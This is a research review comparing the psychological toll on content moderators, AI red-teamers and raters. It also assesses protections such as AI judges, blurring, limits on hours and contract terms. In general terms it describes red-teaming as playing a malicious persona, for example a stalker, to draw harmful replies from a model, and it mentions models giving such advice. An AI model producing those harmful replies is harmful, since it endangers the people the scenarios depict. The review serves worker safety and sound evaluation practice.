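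The Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale has been a standard measure since 2004, but the studies in the review had tested it in only three languages and five countries. Its designers wrote it for clinicians with traumatised clients, and it assumes that workers can choose their cases, whereas moderators take whatever comes next in the queue. The Maslach Burnout Inventory has been tested far more widely, in 23 languages and 32 countries, but it doesn't cover trauma.

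Spence and colleagues wrote their own trauma scale, on which moderators rate 17 statements, such as "I often feel sad" and "most people are not trustworthy". Moderators' answers were consistent across the statements, which shows that the statements are related but not that they measure trauma. In the company survey, scores on this scale had a correlation of 0.77 with scores on the CORE-10, a measure of general distress, so the two share about 59% of their variation. The findings on "secondary trauma" therefore largely repeat the findings on general distress.

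The CORE-10 is better established. Abdelkadir and colleagues note that other researchers have found the longer version it is based on acceptable in Kenya. But a score of 20 may not mean the same in Nairobi as in Manila or London. Gauthier and colleagues gave their questionnaires only to English speakers, and English was probably a second language for many of them.

### The Kenyan diagnoses

In December 2024, the *Guardian* reported that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD. A medical report attributed their PTSD to graphic material such as murders, suicides and child sexual abuse. The diagnoses were gathered as evidence for a lawsuit against Meta, which owns Facebook, and Sama, the outsourcing company that had employed the moderators in Nairobi.

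A medical diagnosis is better evidence of one person's illness than a questionnaire score. But one side in the case obtained these assessments, and people who believe that a job has harmed them are the most likely to sue over it. The assessments suggest that many people became seriously ill. They can't be used to estimate what share of moderators did, so they aren't comparable with the 26% in Gauthier and colleagues' study.

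The diagnoses don't settle the dispute over working conditions either. PTSD requires a traumatic event, so a clinician who identifies the material as that event is already treating it as part of the cause. Poor treatment at work could still have influenced who fell ill and how badly.

In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the country's courts could hear the moderators' claims against Meta, but it did not decide whether the work had made anyone ill. In 2026, Abdelkadir and colleagues still described moderators as taking legal action against platforms and outsourcing companies over their treatment and working conditions.

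As Spence and DeMarco note, a Spanish court ruled in a 2024 case that a content moderator's mental illness was due to the work. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health, but the case was settled, so no court ruled on what had made them ill.

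## Is testing AI models a different hazard from moderating content?

Red-teaming is probably a different hazard from moderation, because red-teamers help to write the harmful text as well as read it. The few studies that include red-teamers are too small to show whether this makes their work more or less damaging than moderation. Rating is much closer to moderation, so the findings on moderators apply better to raters than to red-teamers.

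### The case for a separate hazard

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue most fully that red-teaming is a hazard of its own. They call the work *interactional labor*. A red-teamer takes on the outlook of someone who means harm, works out what that person might want from a model, gets the model to produce a harmful reply, documents the result and starts again. A moderator who reads a stalker's threat knows that someone else wrote it, but a red-teamer who plays a stalker writes the stalker's messages, and the model gives advice on finding the woman only because the red-teamer asked for it.

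The paper's nine authors collected no data. They reason from what happens to people in other jobs, so their argument depends on how comparable those jobs are to testing AI models. Seven of the nine were at Northwestern University and one was at Microsoft Research, but some vendors' blogs wrongly describe the paper as a Microsoft study that measured harm.

Some of the evidence on moral injury comes from people who have killed. Several studies found that US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety. This supports the idea that doing harm can affect people in ways that seeing it does not. But typing messages to a machine to make it safer, as red-teamers do, is different from killing. Moral injury can also come from witnessing a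 wrong, which moderators do all day, so it doesn't cleanly separate red-teaming from moderation.

Actors are a closer comparison because, like testers, they pretend. In cases that Pendse and colleagues collect, actors helped medical trainees practise by playing patients with depression or advancing cancer, and began to notice similar symptoms in their own lives. Others had nightmares about their characters' traumas or mistook the characters' thoughts for their own. Gillespie and colleagues make a similar comparison with undercover police, who sometimes experience a "loss of self" after regularly breaking rules for a good cause.

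These cases show that a role can affect someone after they stop playing it, but not how often this happens. A red-teamer types and may play several people in an afternoon, whereas an actor uses her whole body and may play a part for weeks, and an undercover officer deceives real people. The actors who played patients are a better match for red-teamers who play the person in danger. Whoever played a suicidal character for about 40 exchanges in DistressBench's red-team conversations did work very like theirs.

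Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not protect red-teamers from stress. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment by Slater and colleagues, who repeated Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience in virtual reality. Milgram's volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks to another person. Slater's participants gave shocks of increasing voltage to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory task. They knew she wasn't real, but their bodies and behaviour still showed stress. Participants who dealt with her only through text were also more stressed than at baseline, though less so than those who could see and hear her.

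This is the best of the comparisons because it is an experiment and it tested text. But it measured stress only during a session, so it doesn't support Pendse and colleagues' reference to "extended states of distress". The roles also differ, since the virtual woman was the victim, whereas a model in a red-team test is usually the accomplice and the red-teamer has to imagine the victim.

The paper also carelessly misreports a figure, making the danger look greater. It states that 93.1% of the 188 moderators whom Spence and colleagues surveyed had moderate to severe distress, but the survey's figure for moderate distress or worse was 34.6%.

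### What red-teamers have said

Much of the direct evidence comes from *AURA*, in which Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) studied several kinds of content work. In the summer of 2023, they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or did red-teaming, and interviewed 22. They later discussed the findings with 14 people in workshops. Only nine of those surveyed did any red-teaming, and only four of the nine did nothing else. Seven of the interviewees did red-teaming, and one workshop member was a volunteer AI tester.

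Some of the red-teamers found the work disturbing. One described having to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to learn how people there talk, and then reporting back to the team. Another preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts, because it was reassuring to think "okay, I didn't come up with this". That remark supports the idea that it matters who writes the prompts, since the model's replies could be just as unpleasant either way.

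Others were less affected. One, who did red-teaming only occasionally, found a walk or a game of Tetris was enough after a disturbing image. Another didn't feel affected enough to use the support on offer. Five of the nine red-teamers in the survey had used professional support such as therapy, compared with 48 of all 67 respondents. The red-teamers may have needed it less, but one interviewee said wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors", meaning outside contractors.

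Zhang and colleagues also report moral injury, poorer sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance, and Pendse and colleagues cite these as problems among red-teamers. But the sleep and nightmare scores cover all 67 respondents, most of whom were moderators or labellers. On average, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good (3.46 out of 5) and seldom had nightmares or intrusive thoughts (2.56 out of 7). Several of the more striking descriptions of symptoms come from survey respondents whose jobs Zhang and colleagues don't give.

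The evidence for moral injury is especially weak. Zhang and colleagues write that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they "could feel about themselves". Pendse and colleagues repeat this without the "could", as if it were a general pattern. When the workshop members voted on 11 challenges of the job, moral injury was among the three they agreed with least. But only one AI tester was present, so the vote is poor evidence about red-teaming either way.

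The papers by Zhang, Gillespie and Pendse also share an author, Jina Suh of Microsoft Research, and the last two cite the first. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

Two red-teamers, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, described their experience in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024. Pendse and colleagues quote their account of a "deep emotional toll" and of a dead face they expected to remember for far too long. This is first-hand evidence, but it comes from only two people, who chose to write about it.

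In a newer study from China, *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. One red-teamer felt partly to blame for colleagues' distress, and another said that staff had to look after their own mental health. Ren and colleagues conclude that red-teaming generative AI carries more severe psychological risks than testing ordinary software, but this doesn't tell us how it compares with moderation. They found the toll particularly acute for people who worked with images and video, especially those who had to label graphic or pornographic material, which is the part of the job most like moderation.

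Some interviewees had also been discouraged from doing the job properly. Red-teamers usually started after the product was built, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. One man's boss hinted that the red team should let the defending team win. Another's managers were furious when his team showed it could interfere with a weather system, and they ordered the team to stop. Such pressure could cause moral injury even in a red-teamer who feels no guilt about her own prompts, but Ren and colleagues don't report whether it did.

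### Why Anthropic's red-teamers were mostly positive

Anthropic's 2022 study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked the crowdworkers who attacked the company's models about their wellbeing and found that they mostly felt positive about the tasks. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge this result but argue that it doesn't hold for all red-teamers.

The accounts are compatible because they describe different work. Anthropic's crowdworkers dealt only with text and could choose topics they could tolerate. Their instruction to make a chatbot "behave badly" covered both foul-mouthed jokes and rape threats. Such a task can be an enjoyable puzzle, and a worker who dislikes it can choose a different task. An employee whose job is to test for child exploitation may not be able to refuse. Anthropic also consulted online safety specialists when it designed precautions for the crowdworkers.

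The answers may also make the work seem less upsetting than it was. Crowdworkers who found the task upsetting were probably more likely to stop, and those who stayed had a reason to please a company that might offer them more work. Workers questioned around the time of a task also couldn't report an image that came back to them a month later.

Even an accurate positive average can include people who were badly affected. Suppose 300 people rate the work on a scale from −3 to +3. If 270 of them choose +1 and 30 choose −3, the average is:

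(270 × 1 − 30 × 3) / 300 = +0.6

The average rating is positive, but relying on it would overlook the one person in ten who gave the worst possible rating. Gillespie and colleagues warn against a similar mistake by organisers who declare a red-teaming event safe because nobody used the therapists on call. People may avoid the therapists because of stigma or because they don't realise they need help.

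### The lawsuit against Scale AI

Some contract workers have alleged much worse effects than any of these studies found. On 17 January 2025, they filed a class action in federal court in California against Scale AI (the company behind DistressBench), Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem. They accuse the firms of negligence and of failing to disclose how disturbing the work would be, according to *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit* (Morgante, 2025).

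Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content*, a law firm's summary for employers, describes the complaint in more detail. The workers say they had to enter material about suicidal thoughts, child sexual assault and violence into AI models and monitor the results. Some say they had to hold traumatic conversations with a model for hours, giving it their full attention while it kept asking follow-up questions. They report PTSD, depression and anxiety, and say they had too little warning or support. They also claim moral injury and *institutional betrayal*, meaning the harm an employer does when it fails to prevent or respond properly to highly distressing conditions at work.

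Scale AI disputes the claims. As far as public reports show, no court has ruled on them and the parties have not settled.

Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle a separate case brought by people in California who said it had wrongly treated them as independent contractors and so denied them rights such as overtime pay. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*, a post by a law firm that represents employees, reports that a state court has given the settlement preliminary approval. Scale AI denied liability. The case concerned pay and employment status, so the settlement is not evidence that writing disturbing prompts made anyone ill.

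The claims of psychological harm, like the Kenyan moderators' diagnoses, can't show how common such harm is. But if the description of the work is accurate, some contractors do tasks very different from the ones that Anthropic's crowdworkers enjoyed.

### How the jobs compare

| | Content moderator | Red-teamer | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Text, images and video | Mostly text, often images too | Whatever the model produces, mostly text |
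| Authorship | Others wrote or filmed it | Writes the prompts that provoke the reply | Others wrote the prompts |
| Real victims | Often visible | Usually none, unless the scenario comes from a real account | Same as for the red-teamer |
| Volume | Often hundreds or thousands of items a day | Fewer hours, but deliberately seeks harmful replies | Depends on the queue |
| Secrecy | Confidentiality agreements are common | Often also bars talk of the model's weaknesses | Depends on the contract |
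| Contract | Often outsourced | Employee, contractor, outside expert or volunteer | Often a contractor |

Testing models and moderating content differ less in medium than people tend to assume. Of the nine red-teamers in AURA, eight worked with text and six with images. In China, eight of Ren and colleagues' interviewees tested models that generate images. Text is probably easier to bear than images. In the virtual-reality experiment, people were less stressed when they couldn't see or hear the woman, and skimming a paragraph is easier than forgetting a photograph. But red-teamers can't skim, because each message they write has to respond to the model's last reply.

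Knowing that nobody was hurt should also make the work easier. A moderator may watch a real child being abused and be unable to help, whereas a red-teamer who reads an invented assault doesn't have to wonder what happened to the victim. This relief is incomplete, because a fake sexual image may be based on a photograph of a real person, and a scenario on a survivor's account. A red-teamer also knows that a real user could get the same reply. One red-teamer in AURA said that people notice the work of preventing this only "when something goes wrong".

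Red-teamers in AURA spent less time with content than other workers. Their median was 15 hours a week, usually in stretches of about an hour and a half a day, while 61% of the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours a week. But these hours include harmless content, which makes up much of a moderator's queue, whereas red-teamers are trying to get harmful replies. The moderators abroad in Gauthier and colleagues' study averaged three hours a day on distressing material, which is also 15 hours over a five-day week. The two jobs could therefore involve similar amounts of distressing material.

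The red-teaming figure is also from 2023, when the job was new. Two red-teamers in AURA were already worried about growing demand, and one said their team was "always overbooked".

Secrecy affects both jobs, but it makes it harder for red-teamers to talk about what troubles them. A moderator can tell a friend about a video of a beheading without naming the platform. When a red-teamer is troubled by how easily a model agreed to help a stalker, explaining why may reveal a weakness that the company has told them to keep confidential. Pendse and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements may not cover feelings about the work, but a contractor who isn't sure has good reason to say nothing.

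Whether people can refuse this work or get help depends on their contracts. Gillespie and colleagues note that some outside experts receive prestige, job opportunities or free use of a model instead of money. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists the absence of mental health protections among the workers' problems. The red team on one project in China consisted of four part-time interns.

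Managers can also give the worst tasks to people with little power to object. A woman at a Chinese e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that men had at first done most of the testing for AI-generated pornography. After some of them complained that it was affecting their sex lives, managers gradually gave all of it to women. This is one person's account, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women, so it can't show that the practice is common. But it is a reason not to assume that people who don't complain are unharmed.

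Contractors may also work under close surveillance. The complaint in an employment case against Scale AI alleged that the company's software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, and Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (October 2026) reported an accusation that the company was spying on its AI trainers. In sensitive testing, such monitoring would put survivors at risk as well as workers, because each screenshot of a scenario based on a real account makes another copy of it. If the survivor later asks to withdraw, the testing team may not know that copy exists.

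### Evaluators who are survivors

Some evaluators are survivors, and a company almost certainly has survivors on its staff even if it did not mean to recruit any. About two-thirds of the data labellers and technical support workers in Gauthier and colleagues' comparison group reported a trauma at some time in their lives. That figure includes events such as accidents, so the share who had survived abuse or violence is lower.

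Survivors can notice failures that others miss. Ren and colleagues found that few red-teamers drew on research with users, and that red-teamers gave vague answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. A rater who has been stalked has a specific person in mind. When the model in the invented test tells the woman to delete the tracking app, this rater may remember how quickly her own former partner noticed that he could no longer see where she was.

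A scoring system can easily discard this knowledge. If two raters pass the reply and the survivor fails it, a majority vote passes it. If the company also judges raters by how often they agree with their colleagues, her own rating falls even when she is right. Someone should read her comment before settling the score. She can also be wrong. Another man might react differently from the one she knew, and survivors in Prakash and colleagues' survey were most confident about following advice that experts often considered unsafe. The disagreement is a reason to check the reply against specialist guidance.

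The same knowledge makes the work riskier for her. A scenario may closely resemble what happened to her, and she may have no warning before she opens it. A callous reply to an invented woman may feel as if it were meant for her. People with PTSD react more strongly than others even to a single research questionnaire about trauma, and a rater may read about trauma every day. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues report separate results for survivors, so their studies can't show how much greater the risk is.

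Playing an abuser is probably the most dangerous task for a survivor who tests AI models. At the 2023 DEFCON event, one red-teamer said that people get "more interesting results" when they attack a system from their own experience. For a survivor of stalking, this could mean writing in the words her former partner used. Actors have ways of leaving a role behind, but those methods are not designed for playing a man she lived with.

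A team can also rely too much on a survivor. One red-teamer in AURA wanted a diverse team but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group "can have a long-term effect on you". Gillespie and colleagues also warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative. If only one person on a team is known to be a survivor of rape, her colleagues may start sending her every item about rape, perhaps out of respect. She may then have to choose between doing them all and explaining to her manager why she can't.

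Some survivors will still want to do this work, and it may matter a great deal to them. One survey respondent in AURA, who may not have been a survivor, found it "a bit rewarding" to know that the work kept vulnerable users safe. A survivor can contribute most of what she knows by helping to write the scoring criteria and commenting on the model's replies. If the test needs someone to play a stalker, she can tell a colleague how a stalker would talk, and the colleague can write the messages.

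## Which protections for evaluators work?

Specialists in occupational safety rank protections by how little they depend on the worker. In a noisy factory, the best protection is to replace the loud machine. If that is impossible, the factory can enclose it, then shorten the time people spend beside it, and only as a last resort hand out earmuffs, which fail whenever someone forgets to wear them. A company testing models on sensitive topics should follow the same order. It should first try to remove the distressing material, then reduce how much of it people take in, then organise the work better, and only then help individuals cope.

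Researchers have tested very few of these protections on people who evaluate AI models. Most of the evidence comes from content moderators or laboratory volunteers, and some of it is only what workers say they find helpful.

### Letting an AI judge read first

A team can reduce the amount of disturbing material its raters see by producing less of it. A developer who already knows that a model helps stalkers can start on a fix without collecting a hundred more examples.

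An AI judge can take over much of the remaining reading. For *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), people rated ten replies in each of 1,000 conversations, which took roughly 80 to 170 hours. AI judges broadly followed the human ratings but gave systematically higher scores. This is dangerous because a judge that scores too high passes bad replies that no person then reads.

Figures on how well judges agree with people need care, since two raters can often agree by chance. Suppose a person and a judge each call 90% of replies harmful, choosing them at random. Both will say "harmful" 81% of the time and both will say "harmless" 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of the replies without having read any. A measure called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

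kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two actually agreed on 87% of the replies, kappa would be (0.87 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.28. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) tested a judge on 100 counselling dialogues. The judge agreed with human annotators on 78% to 87% of items, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The researchers also left out dialogues on which an annotator was neutral, and those were probably the hardest to score.

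AI judges have done better when they and the human raters answered specific questions. Bentley and colleagues gave clinicians and AI judges the same 30-item form for their 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) asked two people and three models seven yes-or-no questions about 64 replies to simulated users with psychosis, including whether the reply validated the user's delusion.

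Two other studies show how much human raters agree. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) re-analysed human ratings made with a five-item clinical checklist. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies on eight aspects of safety and quality.

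| Study | Agreement among people | Agreement between judges and people |
|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Reese and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.75 |
| *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* | 0.64 to 0.82 | No comparison |
| Jafari and colleagues | 0.09 to 0.30 | No comparison |

The studies used different statistics, so only large differences between the rows mean much.

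Bentley and colleagues' result is the most encouraging for judges. A judge can agree more easily with the majority of three clinicians than with any one of them, but overall agreement hardly changed (0.76) when the team treated the judge as a fourth rater. Spring Health developed the test and employed everyone who rated the conversations, so an independent check would be useful. The two raters in Reese and colleagues' study appear not to have been clinicians, although clinicians helped write the questions. A majority vote of the three judges in that study scored 0.74, no better than the best judge alone.

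The three psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal. Jafari and colleagues interviewed them and found that each had a consistent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. A judge trained on the average of their scores would imitate an opinion that none of them held.

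Specific questions make it easier for raters to agree, but they can leave out the hardest part of the judgement. Two clinicians can agree that a reply contains a helpline number and still disagree about whether a frightened person would keep talking after reading it. The checklist raters agreed most on whether a reply named a particular source of help (0.82) and least on whether it directly recognised the danger (0.64).

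Even with a detailed form, Bentley and colleagues' clinicians disagreed roughly a quarter of the time. In the most common kind of disagreement, one clinician called the chatbot's behaviour best practice and another saw a high potential for harm. Clinicians who scored replies for OpenAI agreed on 71% to 77% of them, not corrected for chance agreement. Today's models may be better judges than the ones in these studies, but no judge can agree with all the experts when they disagree with each other. A team should send such cases to several people and record the disagreement.

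None of these studies compared a judge's scores with survivors' scores. A judge whose scores match clinicians' could still miss what survivors notice, such as the risk of making an abuser angrier, which came up often in the survey by Prakash and colleagues.

### How much harmful material a judge leaves

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs in a test, of which 500 are harmful. The judge catches 95% of the harmful ones, or 475. It correctly clears 90% of the other 9,500 and wrongly flags the remaining 950, so it flags 475 + 950 = 1,425 outputs in all. The team can then choose how much people read:

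| What people read | Outputs read | Harmful outputs they meet | Harmful outputs no person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Everything the judge flags | 1,425 | 475 | 25 |
| A random 1,000 of the 10,000 | 1,000 | About 50 | About 450 |

Reading only the outputs the judge flags cuts the number people read by 86%, but they still see 95% of the harmful material, and the harmful share of their queue rises from 5% to 33%. If each rater reads 200 outputs a day, 50 raters can read everything in one day without the judge, and each sees ten harmful outputs. With the judge, seven raters can read nearly all the flagged outputs in a day, but each sees about 67 harmful ones. A company that introduces a judge and keeps the old daily quota therefore makes the job much worse for the remaining raters.

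A random audit protects evaluators far better but leaves more outputs unchecked. If evaluators read 1,000 of 10,000 outputs and find 50 harmful ones, the estimated rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large change from one model to the next. An audit of this size can easily miss rare failures. If only five of the 10,000 outputs contain a particular kind of dangerous advice, the chance that the audit includes none of them is about 0.9⁵, or 59%.

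The audit must include outputs that the judge cleared, because people who read only flagged outputs will never find the ones it missed. A random sample of 1,000 would still contain only two or three of the 25 missed outputs, so the team should also test the judge on replies already known to be bad.

Expecting a judge to catch 95% may also be unrealistic. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the four judges caught between 77.4% and 84.9% of the ratings that a majority of the clinicians had marked as potentially very harmful. At those rates, a judge would miss between 76 and 113 of the 500 harmful outputs. Each judge gave almost identical scores when it rated the same conversations again, so running one judge several times would not solve the problem of missed outputs.

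For routine comparisons between models, a random audit is probably better. Reading every flagged output makes sense when the developer is looking for a new kind of failure, or when one missed failure could lead to someone's death.

An output that is harmful to a user may be bearable for a rater to read. One of Bentley and colleagues' judges found a high potential for harm in half of the conversations because the chatbot hadn't checked whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. It gave that rating for sharing information about suicide methods only twice. A missing question rarely upsets someone reading the reply, although the user's messages might. The judge could therefore also sort items by how disturbing they are, so that a manager can divide the worst ones among raters and no one gets them all at once.

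Models can replace red-teamers as well as raters, for example by simulating a user in danger. But Pendse and colleagues warn that automation may leave people with the cases the software handles badly, which could be stranger and more disturbing than what red-teamers see now. Fewer people would do the work, but they might need more protection.

### Blurring, hiding and warning

When someone has to look at an item, software can soften it by blurring or shrinking the image, removing its colour or muting the sound. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier research on such tools dealt mainly with images and video.

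Two experiments tested whether altering images makes them less distressing to review. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan found in 2019 that greyscale eased the emotional effect on people doing real content reviews, while a full blur made the job difficult. In 2020, Das, Dang and Lease tried interactive blurring, which let online workers uncover only what they needed to see. This reduced the emotional effect without making them slower or less accurate. The experiments measured how people felt around the time of the task, so they can't show whether the tools prevent illness over months of work.

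Workers differ in what they want from these tools. The 67 content workers in Zhang and colleagues' study gave their highest average rating to speed controls for video and audio (4.1 out of 5). Those who worked longer without a break found blurring and face-blocking more useful. One interviewee needed a black-and-white filter, while another looked at unfiltered images because the context mattered. About a third of the workers could turn off video but never did. A company could make the protected view the default and let each person turn it off, so that workers don't have to remember to turn it on.

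Greyscale and blurring do little for a rater who has to read a paragraph about a rape. The closest equivalent is to hide the text behind a short label, such as "sexual assault, described in detail", until the rater chooses to open it. A judge could also show only the passage that bears on the question. Two sentences may be enough for a rater to decide whether a model gave a stalker a usable method. But a rater checking whether the reply in the stalking example warned the woman about removing a tracker must read the whole reply, because the warning may be missing. Raters also need the original words to assess tone. The image experiments can't show whether hiding text would help.

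Pendse and colleagues point out that moderators have found it particularly helpful to turn the sound off, and that this may not be possible with voice assistants. A rater can usually work from a transcript instead, unless the test is about how the assistant sounds.

Warnings are popular, but they probably don't make the material less upsetting. Zhang and colleagues' workers gave automatic warnings an average of 3.9 for usefulness. In 2023, Bridgland, Jones and Bellet combined experiments on content warnings and found that the warnings made people more anxious beforehand and had no effect on how upsetting they found the material. Those experiments weren't about people at work. An evaluator might still use a warning to pass an item to a colleague or postpone it, for example if she is about to collect her children from school. If she isn't allowed to act on the warning, it may only give her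 longer to dread the item.

Employers can also limit the hours people spend on distressing material. In AURA, workers who spent more hours a week on content, or longer stretches without a break, slept worse. The correlation was stronger for unbroken stretches (0.43, compared with 0.36 for weekly hours), which modestly supports frequent breaks, though few of these workers were red-teamers. Gauthier and colleagues recommend daily and weekly limits even though hours didn't clearly predict symptoms in their data. Two hours a day may be a sensible starting point for the worst material, but this is a guess because nobody has shown what the limit should be.

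### Tetris after a disturbing image

A game such as Tetris may reduce how often disturbing images come back, although it doesn't reduce people's exposure to them. The theory is that rotating and placing blocks uses the same visual part of working memory needed to hold a vivid image. If someone plays while the memory is fresh or has just been recalled, the brain may store a weaker version of it.

*AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (2025) tested this in a laboratory. Participants watched distressing films, including footage of violence and medical procedures, and typed short descriptions of the scenes, which brought the memories back to mind. Some then played a falling-block game, while a control group listened to a neutral podcast. The game reduced intrusive memories. Because the podcast also passed the time,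 this result fits the idea that the visual part of the game matters. But the researchers counted intrusive memories during the same session, and an evaluator is more likely to worry about images that return at night for weeks.

A trial at an Oxford emergency department also tested Tetris after real trauma. People who had just been in road accidents recalled the event and then played the game, and over the next week they had 62% fewer intrusive memories than a comparison group. The trial had only 71 participants, and their trauma was a single event, whereas an evaluator may read dozens of distressing items a day and would have to play the game repeatedly.

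A written account can also leave a vivid picture in the reader's mind, so the method might work for text, but neither study tested that. The method probably can't help a red-teamer who feels guilty about what she wrote.

A company shouldn't assume that every video game protects evaluators. Gauthier and colleagues class games used as a distraction among the avoidant ways of coping, which were associated with worse symptoms in their samples. The workers in AURA, however, rated distracting activities as one of the more useful ways to cope (3.9 out of 5). The Tetris procedure differs from distraction because it starts with the person briefly and deliberately recalling the memory, whereas someone playing for distraction is trying to avoid thinking about it.

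### Organising the work

Guidance on working conditions is plentiful, and most of it was written for content moderators. OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, recommends rotation, limits on exposure, compulsory breaks, training for managers and giving workers a say in the rules. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, published eight protocols for moderators in 2025. According to OSHwiki's summary, they call for limits on exposure, realistic quotas, compulsory trauma training, counselling, stable jobs with a living wage, joint safety committees, better protection for migrants and the right to organise. These demands are sensible but aren't based on trials, and OSHwiki says only that the measures it lists could help.

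Both lists give workers a role in deciding what is safe, which is mostly missing from AI companies' accounts of their own practice. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI stresses mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent in describing its outside red-teaming, and Anthropic measured its red-teamers' wellbeing. The clinicians who rated suicidal conversations for Bentley and colleagues had their employer's standard mental health support and received a summary of the findings afterwards. Sharing findings this way is worth copying, because moderators who got feedback on how their work helped users were less distressed in the survey by Spence and colleagues. Telling red-teamers which of their discoveries led to a fix would take almost no effort.

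**Hiring.** Gauthier and colleagues found that negative thoughts predicted later symptoms. But a company that used a questionnaire on such thoughts to screen applicants would turn away many people who would have been fine, and it would exclude people for having been depressed. In Britain, employers generally can't ask about health before they offer someone a job, and US disability law has a similar rule.

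It is better to tell applicants what the work involves and let them decide whether to take it. Several workers in AURA had expected an easy job and wanted more warning about the tasks, the material and its possible effects. One suggested asking new staff what they were comfortable with and offering them other work if needed. A company could show applicants a mild example, describe the worst material they might see, and ask which subjects they would rather avoid, without asking why.

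**Refusing a subject.** OSHwiki recommends letting reviewers skip or reassign items without a penalty. This most helps people who know their own limits better than a manager does, such as a survivor who can work on any subject except the one that resembles her own life. It works only if people lose nothing by refusing, so the company should pay contractors for their time or for the items they skip. Managers should also check who receives the refused items. At the Chinese e-commerce company that Ren and colleagues describe, the men complained about reviewing pornography, and the women ended up reviewing all of it.

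Rotating people between distressing and neutral tasks spreads the same material over more people. If a team has 20 hours of distressing work a day, four people can do five hours each or ten people can do two. This reduces the total harm only if the fifth hour does more damage than the first, and the studies of moderators can't show whether it does. In the survey by Spence and DeMarco, the clearest difference was between moderators who saw distressing material every day and those who saw it less often. Giving people whole days without such material may therefore be better than giving everyone a little of it daily. A company with enough staff could try both schedules and compare them.

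Pendse and colleagues recommend varied assignments for another reason. Research on social workers suggests that people tire of caring when every case is the same and they use only a few of their skills. A red-teamer who tests for stalking one week and medical advice the next gets to work on a different kind of problem, in addition to getting a break from material about stalking.

**Colleagues.** Talking to colleagues has some of the strongest support in the research on moderators. *Content moderator coping strategies* reanalyses the open survey by Spence and colleagues to examine how moderators coped. About 83% talked to colleagues about distressing material, and those who did had less distress, fewer signs of trauma and better wellbeing. Talking to people outside work made no difference, possibly because moderators tell their families less, to protect them or because they have signed confidentiality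 agreements.

This doesn't prove that the conversations helped, because people who are already unwell often withdraw from their colleagues, which would produce the same pattern. Still, peer support is cheap and unlikely to do much harm if it is voluntary and people don't describe graphic details to colleagues who haven't asked for them. Pendse and colleagues suggest paying current and former moderators to act as peer supporters for red-teamers. Companies would have to set up such contact for freelancers who work alone at home, and pay them for the time.

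**Confidentiality.** Pendse and colleagues propose that red-teamers from different companies should meet to talk about how the work feels. Contracts should say plainly that this is allowed. A clause might read:

> You may talk to anyone about how this work affects you and about its general subject. You may not reveal prompts that get past a model's safeguards, or any detail of a survivor's account.

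The second sentence protects survivors as well as the company. An evaluator can tell her partner that she spent the day on stalking and felt sick afterwards without mentioning the chemist's or the phone call. She may need to tell a therapist more, and the contract should allow that as long as she leaves out anything that could identify the survivor.

**Contracts.** Job security affects whether people can use the other protections. According to OSHwiki, EU workplace safety law generally doesn't cover the self-employed, so a freelance evaluator is responsible for her own health and safety even when the client has introduced protections. A company can therefore reduce its duties by hiring freelancers for the worst tasks. It could instead give everyone who does the same work the same protections by contract.

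The 2024 EU directive on platform work covers some freelancers too, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It requires platforms to assess the risks that automated monitoring and decision systems pose to workers, including psychological risks. It also bars platforms from using such systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. This limits one of Gauthier and colleagues' ideas, detecting stress from slower reactions or regular ratings of distress, though they propose giving the results to the worker and not to the employer. A private tool that the worker can switch off would come closer to the rule's purpose, but a company should take legal advice before building one.

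**After the job ends.** OSHwiki also recommends follow-up when a contract finishes. Some former moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that they got worse after leaving, so they would have needed help when they no longer had an employer to provide it. The same could happen to a red-teamer hired for six weeks. Nobody has tested how long this care should last. A company could pay for counselling for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and let people arrange it without going through their old manager.

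### Counselling, training and leaving a role

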